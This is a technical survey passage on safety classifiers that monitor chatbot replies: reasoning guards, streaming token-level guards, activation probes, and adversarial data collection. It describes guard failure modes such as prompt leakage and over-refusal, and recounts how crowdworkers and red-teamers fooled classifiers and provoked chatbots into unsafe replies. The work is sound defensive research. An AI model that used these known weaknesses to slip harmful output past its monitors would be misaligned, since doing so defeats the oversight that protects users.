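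The training method, Group-Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), compares several outputs for the same input. Suppose three outputs receive rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.4. Subtracting the average gives 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. GRPO makes the first output more likely and the other two less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from a frozen copy of itself.

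The next table gives F1 scores on three sets of replies, including scores for versions of RSafe with one of its two components removed. WildGuard outputs its verdict without reasoning.

| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RSafe | 92.1 | 83.2 | 81.6 |
| RSafe without reasoning | 84.6 | 72.0 | 47.4 |
| RSafe without reinforcement learning | 84.0 | 71.7 | 37.4 |
| WildGuard | 92.6 | 84.1 | 93.0 |

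RSafe needed both training and reasoning. Asking the untrained model to reason was not enough, and a version trained without reasoning scored well below the full one. But WildGuard, which does not reason, scored higher than RSafe on all three datasets, so a guard doesn't need to reason to do well on data similar to its training data. RSafe's training examples also came from the training portions of the datasets Zheng and colleagues tested it on here.

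Reasoning should help most with an unfamiliar policy. RSafe had not trained on WildGuardTest, where its F1 with its usual categories was 77.2, the same as Llama Guard's. When Zheng and colleagues gave RSafe the test's own categories, its F1 rose to 82.3. They report no result for Llama Guard with those categories, although it also accepts a policy in its input. The gain therefore shows that RSafe can use a new policy, but not that reasoning makes this possible. The test also concerned harmful prompts, with no replies to judge.

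### OpenAI's policy readers

OpenAI released two reasoning guards in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with weights that anyone can download. A developer supplies a written policy and some content, which may be a user's message, a reply or a whole chat. The model then writes out its reasoning and a conclusion. The policy doesn't have to be about safety. For example, OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use a policy for finding posts about cheating.

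The models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. Because the policy is ordinary text, OpenAI can revise it faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model under a strict policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns about the risks.

It is harder to say how well these guards follow a policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The 120b safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the 20b model on 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking (a much more general model) and 32.5% for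 the ordinary gpt-oss-120b.

These figures look low partly because the scoring is strict. If a text came with ten policies and a model judged each one correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right on only 48% of texts. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so readers can't convert the results into an error rate per policy. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is more informative, since it suggests that the additional training made the model much better at following policies.

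Guards that accept a changeable policy can also be less accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Its reasoning guards make most sense when a policy is new or changes often, or when there are too few labelled examples. For a stable policy with plenty of labels, a dedicated classifier may well be cheaper and more accurate.

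### Rewarding the reasoning itself

RSafe's reward depends on the format and the verdict, so a bad argument that happens to end in the right answer earns full marks. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tried to reward one part of the reasoning directly. They had people write a one-sentence description of what the user wanted for each of 1,275 difficult prompts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to write some reasoning, a statement of the user's intent and a verdict, with the reward

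$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{label}}\times R_{\text{length}}\times R_{\text{intent}}$$

The reward is the product of its terms, so a wrong verdict makes the whole reward zero. The length term penalises intent statements much longer or shorter than the human ones. For the last term, another language model judges whether the statement agrees with the human description.

Across five sets of user prompts, average F1 was 81.8 when the reward covered only format and verdict, and 83.6 with the full reward. Both versions wrote down an intent, so the 1.8-point gain comes from rewarding its accuracy and length. The evidence for a real difference is fairly good, because each average lies outside the other's 95% confidence interval. The reward is noisy, though. On 100 sampled cases, the judge model's judgments matched a human expert's 74% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other on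 80%.

A guard can describe a prompt's intent correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Ferrao and colleagues found a few harmless prompts for which two of their models described the intent in almost the same way but gave opposite verdicts. The model that was wrong had apparently reacted to alarming words in the prompt. *ConsisGuard* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch between a guard's reasoning and its decision a "deliberation-to-enforcement gap". OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can also contain invented content that does not reflect the policy it was given. The reasoning may help a moderator spot mistakes, but it may not explain how the model reached its verdict.

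Ferrao and colleagues ran all their tests on prompts, and they caution that the gains may not carry over to judging replies. For example, a guard that concentrates on the user's intent might become more prone to prompt leakage.

### What the reasoning costs

A decoder writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. Llama Guard needs one such step for its score, whereas a reasoning guard might need hundreds. Ferrao and colleagues measured three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on user prompts:

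| Training | Output | Time per prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning on human labels | Intent and verdict | 4.66 ms | 79.1 |
| Further training on its own errors | Intent and verdict | 5.52 ms | 81.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the full reward | Reasoning, intent and verdict | 25.28 ms | 83.6 |

The reasoning version took 4.6 times as long as the second version and gained 2.4 points. Some of that gain may come from the training method, which also changed.

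The absolute times probably understate how long a user would wait for a single verdict. A model of this size normally takes several milliseconds to generate one token, so it could hardly produce a whole sentence in 4.66 ms. The figures are most likely averages over many prompts processed together. The ratios between them are a better guide to relative speed.

OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. To limit this overhead, it uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs the reasoner in the background while the conversation continues.

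Average scores on public benchmarks don't strongly support running a reasoning guard on every message. In Ferrao and colleagues' comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b averaged 80.7, while WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters and doesn't reason, averaged 80.4. These results are again for prompts, not replies.

### Scores, size and languages

The designs differ most in what a developer can change without retraining and in how easily they yield a usable score.

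| | Encoder with a fixed head | *GLiGuard* | Llama Guard | Reasoning guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Fixed by the training labels | Choice of supported labels | Text in the input | Text in the input |
| Several categories at once | Yes, with sigmoids | Yes, with sigmoids | Yes, as a list after the verdict | Depends on the requested output |
| Source of the score | Head | Head | First token | Verdict after the reasoning |
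| Text written before the score | None | None | None | The full reasoning |

Llama Guard outputs a list of categories without a convenient probability for each one. Inan and colleagues got separate scores by running the model once per category, with only that category in the policy. Six categories therefore need six runs, while an encoder with sigmoid outputs produces all its scores in one run.

A reasoning guard complicates even the overall score. By the time it reaches the verdict, its own argument has usually settled the matter, so the probability of "unsafe" at that point will tend to be close to 0 or 1. A different argument might have led to the opposite verdict. The score that a developer wants is an average over all the arguments t that the model could have written:

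$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid c,r)=\sum_t P(t\mid c,r)\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid c,r,t)$$

One can estimate the probability of an "unsafe" verdict by running the guard repeatedly. If 7 of 10 runs end in "unsafe", the estimate is 0.7, but it takes ten times the compute of a single run. Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI, and Ferrao and colleagues all report accuracy or F1, which need only a yes-or-no verdict, so their main results give little indication of how well a reasoning guard would rank replies by risk or respond to a change of threshold. Encoders can also give misleadingly extreme scores. Fastino Labs found early versions of *GLiGuard* overconfident and added a term to the training loss to counteract this.

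Newer results on size fit the pattern that Xu and colleagues found in 2020. *RealGuard* (2026) includes a comparison of guards on five sets of replies. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 65.1, and Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, has 64.4. Each detects only a little over half of the harmful replies. WildGuard, which is smaller than either, averages 77.9. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models have identical F1 scores of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, and on ToxicChat the smaller one is slightly ahead, at 79.9 against 79.3. (Both models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they are closer in computing cost than their names suggest.)

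None of these is a controlled test of size, because the Llama Guard models and WildGuard also differ in their training data and policies. But they do show that parameter count is a poor guide when choosing a guard. *GLiGuard* has only 0.3 billion parameters, but it had the second-best average F1 on replies in a comparison with six decoders of 7 to 27 billion. Fastino Labs also measured up to 17 times lower latency than the decoders. These are the vendor's own figures. They come from established benchmarks, so they don't show how the small encoder would handle an unusual policy.

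Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Encoders Suffice?* that encoders have an inherent advantage, because judging safety is a matter of understanding text and an encoder can process the entire input in both directions. For a finished reply, a decoder's disadvantage is smaller than this suggests, because its verdict comes after the whole conversation. However, a decoder can't revise its representation of the user's question after it has processed the reply.

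Jeon and colleagues tried to compare the designs directly. They trained an encoder on the majority verdicts of seven automated judges and held back about 42,900 replies for testing. But the test labels came from the original benchmarks and describe the prompts, so a reply that refuses a harmful request still counts as harmful, and a classifier with severe prompt leakage could score well. A fair comparison would need labels for the replies themselves.

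There is even less evidence on languages. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned only on English and do not promise adequate performance in other languages. Ferrao and colleagues also selected English prompts. The Qwen Team's generative guards are multilingual, and nothing in an encoder's design prevents it from being multilingual too.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages on general knowledge questions in a chat setting. At the highest reasoning level, the 120b model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. A guard that understands Yoruba less well will probably also judge Yoruba replies less well, and being able to read a new policy won't make up for misunderstanding the conversation. OpenAI notes that the test doesn't directly measure classification, so the size of any such gap is unknown.

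## Judging a reply while it is being written

Chat systems usually show a reply as the generator writes it. A classifier that waits for the finished reply gives its verdict after the user has read most of the text. The developer could hold the reply back until the check is complete, but at 40 tokens a second a 400-token reply would take ten seconds to appear. A streaming classifier avoids this wait by repeatedly scoring the prefix, the part of the reply that exists so far:

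$$s_t=P(\text{unsafe}\mid c,r_{1:t})$$

Here r₁:ₜ is the first t tokens of the reply. When the score passes the threshold, the system can stop the reply or replace it.

Decoders suit judging a partial reply because the vector at position t depends only on the context and the first t tokens of the reply, so it stays the same when the generator adds more tokens. The guard can keep its earlier calculations and process only the new token. In an encoder, each new token would change the vectors of all the earlier ones.

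A partial reply is harder to judge than a finished one. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins with what someone would first need to synthesise a compound. It could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. A guard that flags the opening will interrupt legitimate chemistry lessons, but part of the procedure will get through if the reply is flagged only once the classification is certain.

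A streaming classifier also has many chances to raise a false alarm, because a flag at any token can end the reply. If it wrongly flagged one safe token in 10,000, and these errors were independent, it would block about 5% of safe 500-token replies. Real errors cluster, so the share would probably be lower.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal on four collections of sensitive but harmless requests, with GPT-4o writing the replies. The rate was 28.4% for the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard model and 17.1% for the model of the same size that reads the finished reply. The largest streaming model had a rate of 11.4%, so size also matters.

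### A label for every token

Safety datasets usually have one label per reply, but a token-level guard needs to learn where the reply becomes unsafe. The streaming models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* have a classification head that scores each new token. To make the token labels, the Qwen Team sampled continuations from every prefix of an unsafe reply and scored them with its guard for finished replies. The boundary was the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe, provided that a language model judge gave the same result. Tokens before the boundary count as safe, and later ones as unsafe or controversial. In use, the guard flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row.

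Judging prefixes reduces accuracy somewhat. On six sets of English replies, the streaming models have average F1 scores of 78.8, 81.0 and 80.4, in order of size, compared with 81.3, 83.6 and 83.6 for the versions that read finished replies.

HaloGuard 2.0 also puts a linear head on the final vector at each reply token. Lenin and colleagues call the start of the first harmful passage the onset. If a reply politely refuses for 30 tokens and then gives a dangerous procedure, tokens 1 to 30 are labelled 0 and all later tokens are labelled 1. To find the onset in most of the training data, a judge model quoted the first harmful passage, and Lenin and colleagues located the quotation in the text. In the first round of training, tokens within 16 positions of the onset counted five times as much in the loss, which concentrated training on detecting when a reply becomes harmful.

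HaloGuard 2.0 flags a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. The single-token rule lets it catch harmful answers that are only one token long. A rule that required a long run of high scores would miss these answers, but the misses would barely lower average F1 because benchmarks contain few such answers.

The guard averaged an F1 of 83.6 on the same six sets, raising each flag before it had processed the end of the reply. It still missed 19.5% of the unsafe replies overall, and 30.1% of those in WildGuardTest.

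Lenin and colleagues report a computing time of 0.37 milliseconds per token when one H100 processor checks 64 replies at once. The delay for each token is longer because all 64 replies wait for the same 23.7-millisecond step, so the guard could not keep up with a generator that writes more than about 42 tokens a second per reply. A step for a single reply takes almost as long, at 22.2 milliseconds. Most of that time is the overhead of launching operations on the processor, which Lenin and colleagues expect further engineering to reduce.

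### How a guard can score well without reading the answer

The prompt leakage in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 came from its training data. About 98% of the 144,721 unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the correct label was already "unsafe" when the reply was only a word such as "Sure" or "The". The guard could predict that label only from the prompt, so it could reduce its loss by classifying the prompt and repeating that label at every later token.

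Lenin and colleagues exposed this shortcut with 332 matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies, in which the unsafe reply became harmful only partway through. The guard judged 13.9% of the pairs correctly, flagged both replies in 45.8%, and flagged neither in 40.4%. On the unsafe replies, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

The guard never flagged only the safe reply in a pair, which Lenin and colleagues interpret as further evidence that it was judging the prompt. That inference is doubtful, because a guard that completely ignored the reply could not have separated any pair, and this one separated about 46, each time flagging only the unsafe reply. The early flags are better evidence. In a later version of the guard, 37% of false alarms still came within the first three tokens of the reply.

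Adding safe examples did not solve the problem. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe, the false positive rate halved but recall fell by 17 points, because the guard had started to treat whole topics as safe. They then built a corrective set of 106,043 counterfactual replies, which paired every safe reply with an unsafe reply to the same prompt. The two replies had similar vocabulary and length, but only the unsafe one gave practical help with something harmful, so the guard could not tell from the prompt which reply was unsafe.

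The same generator had to write both twins, because otherwise the guard could learn to tell them apart by recognising the generator. In an earlier attempt with different generators, the share of pairs that the guard judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to differences in style. About half of the unsafe twins in the final set open with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. A generator wrote the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the exact point where the harmful text begins is known.

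Further training on the corrective set alone lowered the guard's benchmark score, so Lenin and colleagues released the average of the original and corrective models' weights. The averaged model raised 912 false alarms on the six benchmarks, down from 1,465, but averaging made the guard worse at catching harm that starts mid-reply. In an earlier round, the corrective model caught 72.6% of these onsets with an average F1 of 76.3, while the averaged model caught 47.6% with an average F1 of 81.0. A developer who chose by F1 alone would pick the averaged model, which is worse at a streaming guard's main task.

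### Forecasting the rest of the reply

A guard can also estimate how harmful the reply is likely to become. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to predict

$$V(c,r_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde r\sim q}\big[O(c,\;r_{1:t}\,\Vert\,\tilde r)\big]$$

Here r̃ is a possible continuation, q is the distribution it comes from, and O is a safety judge that scores the completed reply from 0 to 1. The double bar joins the prefix to the continuation.

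Nobody can calculate this average over all possible continuations, so Kavumba and colleagues estimated it from samples. For each prefix they chose, four Llama and Qwen models wrote four continuations each, and the largest Qwen3Guard model for finished replies scored the completed replies. If 12 of the 16 replies scored 1 and the others scored 0, the training target for that prefix would be 0.75. The target for the last token of the reply was the dataset's own label.

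An opening such as "The" has a low target if most continuations are harmless, even when the original reply became dangerous. An opening that nearly always leads to harmful instructions has a high target before any instruction appears. Kavumba and colleagues contrast this with Qwen3Guard's search for a boundary, but the Qwen Team also sampled continuations in that search. The main difference is that StreamGuard learns a graded risk, while Qwen3Guard learns a sudden change of label.

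To measure timing, Kavumba and colleagues used 813 unsafe replies in which the Qwen Team had marked the passage where harm begins, usually a single sentence. A flag is on time if it comes by the end of that passage. The last column shows false alarms on a separate set of safe replies to questions that look alarming. All the guards have about 8 billion parameters.

| Guard and training target | On time | Late | Missed | Safe replies flagged |
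|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard, boundary | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average of the 16 scores | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The timing figures mean little without the last column, because a guard that flagged every reply at the second token would always be on time. With the average as its target, StreamGuard caught more harm than Qwen3Guard without raising more false alarms. On the six benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues also used, its average F1 was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for the same-size Qwen3Guard streaming model.

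The forecast depends on which model is expected to finish the reply. The guard was on time for 93.8% of unsafe replies when a single Llama model generated all the continuations, and for 85.9% when a single Qwen model did. A forecast may therefore overestimate the risk for a generator that refuses more often than the models that generated the continuations.

Producing the training data by sampling takes a lot of computation, but Kavumba and colleagues did not need a target for every token. Labelling one token in eight gave the same average F1 as their main setup. The targets are attached to stretches of text, so they also work for models that split text into different tokens. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on them reached an average F1 of 81.3. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and the slowest took nearly as long as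 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes to write a token.

Wang and colleagues use an explicit forecast to reject false alarms. When their token-level guard flags a reply, a second copy of the model with a small add-on summarizes the likely continuation, reasons about the whole reply and labels it safe or unsafe. The system blocks the reply only if both checks label it unsafe. The second check reduced over-refusal on the GPT-4o replies from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. Some increase is expected because the second check can only cancel alarms. The generator keeps writing while the check runs, so an unsafe reply may continue for a while before the system blocks it.

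### Checking one sentence at a time

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the reply after each sentence, because a single token often carries too little meaning to judge. It holds each sentence in a buffer until the guard has passed it. While the guard checks one sentence, the generator writes the next. If the guard catches an unsafe sentence, the user never sees it. A token-level guard without a buffer, by contrast, has already released the tokens between the start of the unsafe content and the flag.

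The delay depends on whether the guard can check one piece of the reply before the generator finishes the next. Yu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds per check and estimated the delay by replaying their test replies at different speeds. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 short pieces. At 160 tokens a second, the generator takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a piece, so only the final check adds to the total time. Pausing the generator for every check would add 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the guard falls slightly behind and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These estimates leave out the wait for the first piece, which would be about half a second for a generator that writes 20 tokens a second.

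SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 62,000 full and partial conversations. For unsafe replies, Yu and colleagues took more of the partial conversations from around the sentence where harm first appears. On WildGuardTest, a version trained only on full replies flagged 53.9% of unsafe replies by the end of the first sentence, while the version also trained on partial replies flagged 83.5%. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard model flagged 33.8%. SentGuard and Qwen3Guard had similar false positive rates, at 4.5% and 4.0%.

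Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones, though the false positive rate varied widely and reached 15.2% on SafeRLHF. Detection speed is measured from the start of the reply rather than from where the harm begins, so a guard that judged only the prompt could also appear very fast. SentGuard's low false positive rate on WildGuardTest is some evidence that it does more than this, since most of that benchmark's safe replies answer harmful-sounding prompts.

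### Reading the generator's own activations

The guards described so far are separate models that process text the generator has already processed. A linear probe instead reads the generator's activations, the internal vectors that it computes anyway for each token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's chat models, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its score at token t is

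$$p_t=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t+b)$$

The vector ψₜ joins the activations from all the generator's layers into one list. W holds one learned weight for each number in the list, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. The quantity in brackets is the logit, zₜ.

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a generator with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that is about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

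A single token can have a high logit by chance, so Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over a sliding window of M tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

They used a window of 16. Suppose that a safe reply has logits of −3 except for one spurious spike of 5. (The numbers are invented.) Without smoothing, the spike has a score of σ(5) = 0.99 and the guard stops the reply. With smoothing, the window contains fifteen values of −3 and one of 5:

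$$\bar z_t=\frac{15\times(-3)+5}{16}=-2.5,\qquad \sigma(-2.5)\approx 0.08$$

The score stays far below a threshold of 0.5, but averaging delays the detection of real harm. If the logits change permanently from −3 to 2, the average does not rise above 0 until the tenth token after the change. A window average can also miss a very short harmful answer, although weapons instructions detailed enough to be useful are rarely that short.

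When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It mixes each new logit with the previous average, so the system stores one number per reply instead of the last 16 logits.

### Training every token from one label

Each of the probe's training examples has a single label y for the whole exchange (the user's input and the reply). Copying that label to every token causes a problem when two exchanges begin in the same harmless way and only one becomes harmful. The shared opening is labelled 1 in one exchange and 0 in the other, so the probe would minimise the ordinary cross-entropy loss by scoring the harmless opening 0.5, as a borderline case.

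Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to tokens where the probe already suspects harm:

$$L=\sum_{t=M}^{T}w_t\,\text{CE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and T is the number of tokens in the exchange. The temperature τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits.

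Suppose a harmful exchange has two scored positions, with a smoothed logit of −3 in the harmless opening and 3 in the harmful part. The label is 1, so the opening has a loss of 3.05, but its weight is only 0.0025. The harmful part has a loss of 0.05 and a weight of 0.9975. The weighted total is 0.06, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.55. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the total loss.

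In a harmless exchange with the same two logits, the position with the logit of 3 would be a false alarm, with nearly all the weight and a loss of 3.05. This matches how a streaming classifier works in practice, since one confident mistake is enough to stop a safe reply.

The weights also explain how the probe can begin to locate harm without labels marking where it is. Early in training, its logits are similar everywhere, so all tokens have similar weights. Training on harmful exchanges pushes the score up at every token, and training on harmless ones pushes it down. These effects roughly cancel in openings that both kinds of exchange share. In passages found only in harmful exchanges, the upward effect is stronger, so the logits rise and those tokens get more weight.

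However, the same training process can lead the probe to rely on the prompt. If every harmful exchange in the training data began with an obviously harmful request, the probe could achieve a low loss by giving a high score as soon as the reply started. Labels on whole exchanges can't prevent this unless the data also contain similar requests with safe replies.

### Accuracy and delay with internal probes

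Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain weapons information. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a separate classifier about a third of that size. It did worse without the smoothing or the weighted loss, and when it read fewer layers. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the complete Constitutional Classifiers++ system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

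Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if harmful text had already appeared. The result therefore does not measure how quickly the probe reacts, and they acknowledge that this way of counting may understate the success rate of attacks.

*PGuard* measures timing, although its modules are more elaborate than a linear probe. At each token, they set the weight of each of several layers. The training labels apply to segments of a reply, and the loss uses selected tokens near the end of each segment. Segment labels locate harm more precisely than a label for the whole exchange and take less work than labelling every token.

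When PGuard flagged an unsafe reply, it did so within the first tenth of the reply's length 86.3% of the time. That figure excludes unsafe replies that PGuard missed, and it does not show whether the flag came before or after the harmful content began. Early detection is also easier if most unsafe replies are harmful from the start, as they were in HaloGuard's original training data.

PGuard's best average F1 on replies is 86.0, between the 83.0 of the largest streaming Qwen3Guard model and the 86.6 of the largest one that reads finished replies. Depending on the version, PGuard added 0.8% to 2.3% to the total running time of a 122-billion-parameter generator and flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of replies in ordinary harmless traffic. That flag rate is over twenty times what Cunningham and colleagues allowed their probe, but their probe covers only weapons, while PGuard covers many kinds of harm.

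Both designs require access to the generator's internals, which developers who use a commercial model through its public interface do not normally have. They also depend on one particular generator, because activations have different meanings in different models. A developer who replaces the generator has to train a new probe, whereas a text-based guard such as StreamGuard can stay in place.

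## Training data, labels and adversarial collection

Encoders, guard models and probes learn from examples with labels such as "safe" or "unsafe". To produce the labels, a developer turns a written policy into questions that an annotator can answer, gathers conversations that follow each rule and conversations that break it, and has people or other models label them. Most of the data is used for training and the rest for testing.

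### From a policy to labelled replies

Sun and colleagues built DiaSafety, the dataset of context-sensitive unsafety, in the usual way. They took most of the conversations from Reddit forums likely to contain each type of harm, and had chatbots write further replies to the contexts they had collected. For three of the five categories, crowdworkers first judged the reply alone. If it was harmless, workers judged it again with its context, and the majority answer from three workers became the label. Automatic classifiers labelled the other two categories, unauthorised expertise and agreeing with toxicity.

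Most ordinary replies are safe, so labelling a random sample wastes effort. Sun and colleagues labelled 100 examples themselves, trained a classifier on them, and sent workers the replies it scored as relatively likely to be unsafe. The workers' labels improved the classifier, and the team ran this cycle three times. This method probably left gaps in the data, because workers were less likely to see unsafe replies that the early classifier had scored low.

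Unsafe replies are hard to collect from modern chat models, which refuse most harmful requests. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team got them from base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training. A guard trained on these replies could learn to recognise a base model's style instead of the harm. Lenin and colleagues ran into a similar problem when different generators wrote their safe and unsafe twins.

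The developer also has to choose the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Dinan and colleagues used nine safe examples for each offensive one, while 45% of DiaSafety's replies are unsafe. The ratio acts as the classifier's estimate of how common unsafe replies are, which is the last term in the log-odds formula in the first section. Doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds that an ideal classifier assigns to "unsafe". A reply's score would drop from 0.60 (odds of 1.5) to 0.43 (odds of 0.75), and the reply would then pass a filter with a threshold of 0.5. The Qwen Team found that changing the ratio moved its guard's boundary between safe and unsafe. Dinan and colleagues corrected for this shift after training by adjusting the bias in the final layer on separate validation data.

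The choice of safe examples matters as much as their number. Hard negatives are safe examples that look unsafe. The Qwen Team paired a question about how to make a bomb with one about how to make a cake, so that its guard would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard for user prompts, uses hard negatives much more heavily. Of its 1.26 million examples, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a specific rule, and only 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts.

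Without enough hard negatives, a classifier can learn to predict the label from a superficial feature. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports that 60% of another guard model's 327,714 training examples are safe, but only 23% of the adversarial examples are, compared with 75% of the others. A classifier trained on this mixture could lower its loss by treating attack-like wording as unsafe, even in a harmless message.

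### Build it, break it, fix it

Dinan and colleagues wanted training examples that their classifier would get wrong. They began with a BERT model trained on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the model marked as safe. A worker could earn five points in a session, with two attempts at each point, but the points had no cash value. Half the time, the interface suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

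After collecting 1,000 successful messages, Dinan and colleagues retrained the classifier on them and started a new round. In the second and third rounds, a message had to fool both the original model and the newest one. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Requiring messages to fool both models explains little of this fall, because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the newest model but not the original.

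For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. Annotators examined 100 of these and 100 from the first adversarial round. The adversarial messages contained less profanity but more indirect language. More of them used negation (23% against 12%) and figurative language (19% against 11%). Some depended on knowledge of the world, for example that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

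The table shows F1 on the offensive class for the original classifier and for two versions with additional training data of equal size:

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| With ordinary messages added | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| With adversarial messages added | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

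The original classifier scored zero because a message entered the adversarial set only if that classifier passed it. The gap between 41.8 and 67.6 is more useful because it shows that the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. It also reflects the usual advantage of training and testing on data from the same source. Training on ordinary messages helped less as the attacks became subtler, with F1 falling from 68.6 on first-round messages to 13.7 on third-round ones.

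On Wikipedia comments, the adversarial training raised recall from 81.5% to 86.1% but lowered precision from 85.3% to 71.4%, because the classifier wrongly flagged more safe comments. One likely reason is that workers searched only for offensive messages that the classifier passed, not for safe messages that it flagged. All the new safe examples came from friendly small talk, which contains few messages that could be mistaken for offensive ones.

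In a fourth round, workers continued an existing conversation, and their average score rose again, to 2.89. They could now offend by implication, as when one speaker said they worked at a gas station and a worker replied "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station". Such messages were hard to detect because the classifiers the workers had to beat took only the reply as input.

The score of 2.89 may understate how much easier the task became. The classifiers passed 76.8% of the messages workers submitted in this round, compared with 18.3% in the third. With two attempts per point, a pass rate of 76.8% should produce an average score of about 4.7. The same calculation gives 4.7, 2.6 and 1.7 for the first three rounds, close to the reported scores, so the mismatch in the fourth is puzzling. Either figure implies that the classifiers were easier to fool when workers could use the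 context.

### Provoking the chatbot

People wrote every offensive message in Dinan and colleagues' data, but a deployed classifier has to catch offensive messages written by chatbots, often in reply to someone trying to provoke them. Xu and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to hold 14-message conversations with a chatbot and goad it into unsafe replies. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other annotators checked the labels. The dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages.

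The workers' instructions affected the data they collected. Many workers first swore at the chatbot, which produced messages that existing classifiers could already catch. New instructions suggested open questions about sensitive topics, and the chatbots then gave more unsafe replies while the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages. Workers also got unsafe replies more often later in a conversation, probably because they had found that chatbot's weaknesses.

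Adding these conversations to the older training data raised the F1 of Xu and colleagues' larger encoder on chatbot conversations from 60.7 to 80.8. Unlike the older data, the new data came from deliberate provocation and included context. To separate the effects of these two differences, Xu and colleagues trained a version that saw each new message without its conversation, and it scored 78.3. The new messages alone thus account for 17.6 points of the improvement, and the context for only 2.5.

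Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial part matters most. The control supports ranking it above context, but doesn't separate the effect of provocation from the advantage of training and testing on the same collection of conversations. A better control would be an equal number of ordinary, friendly conversations with the same chatbots.

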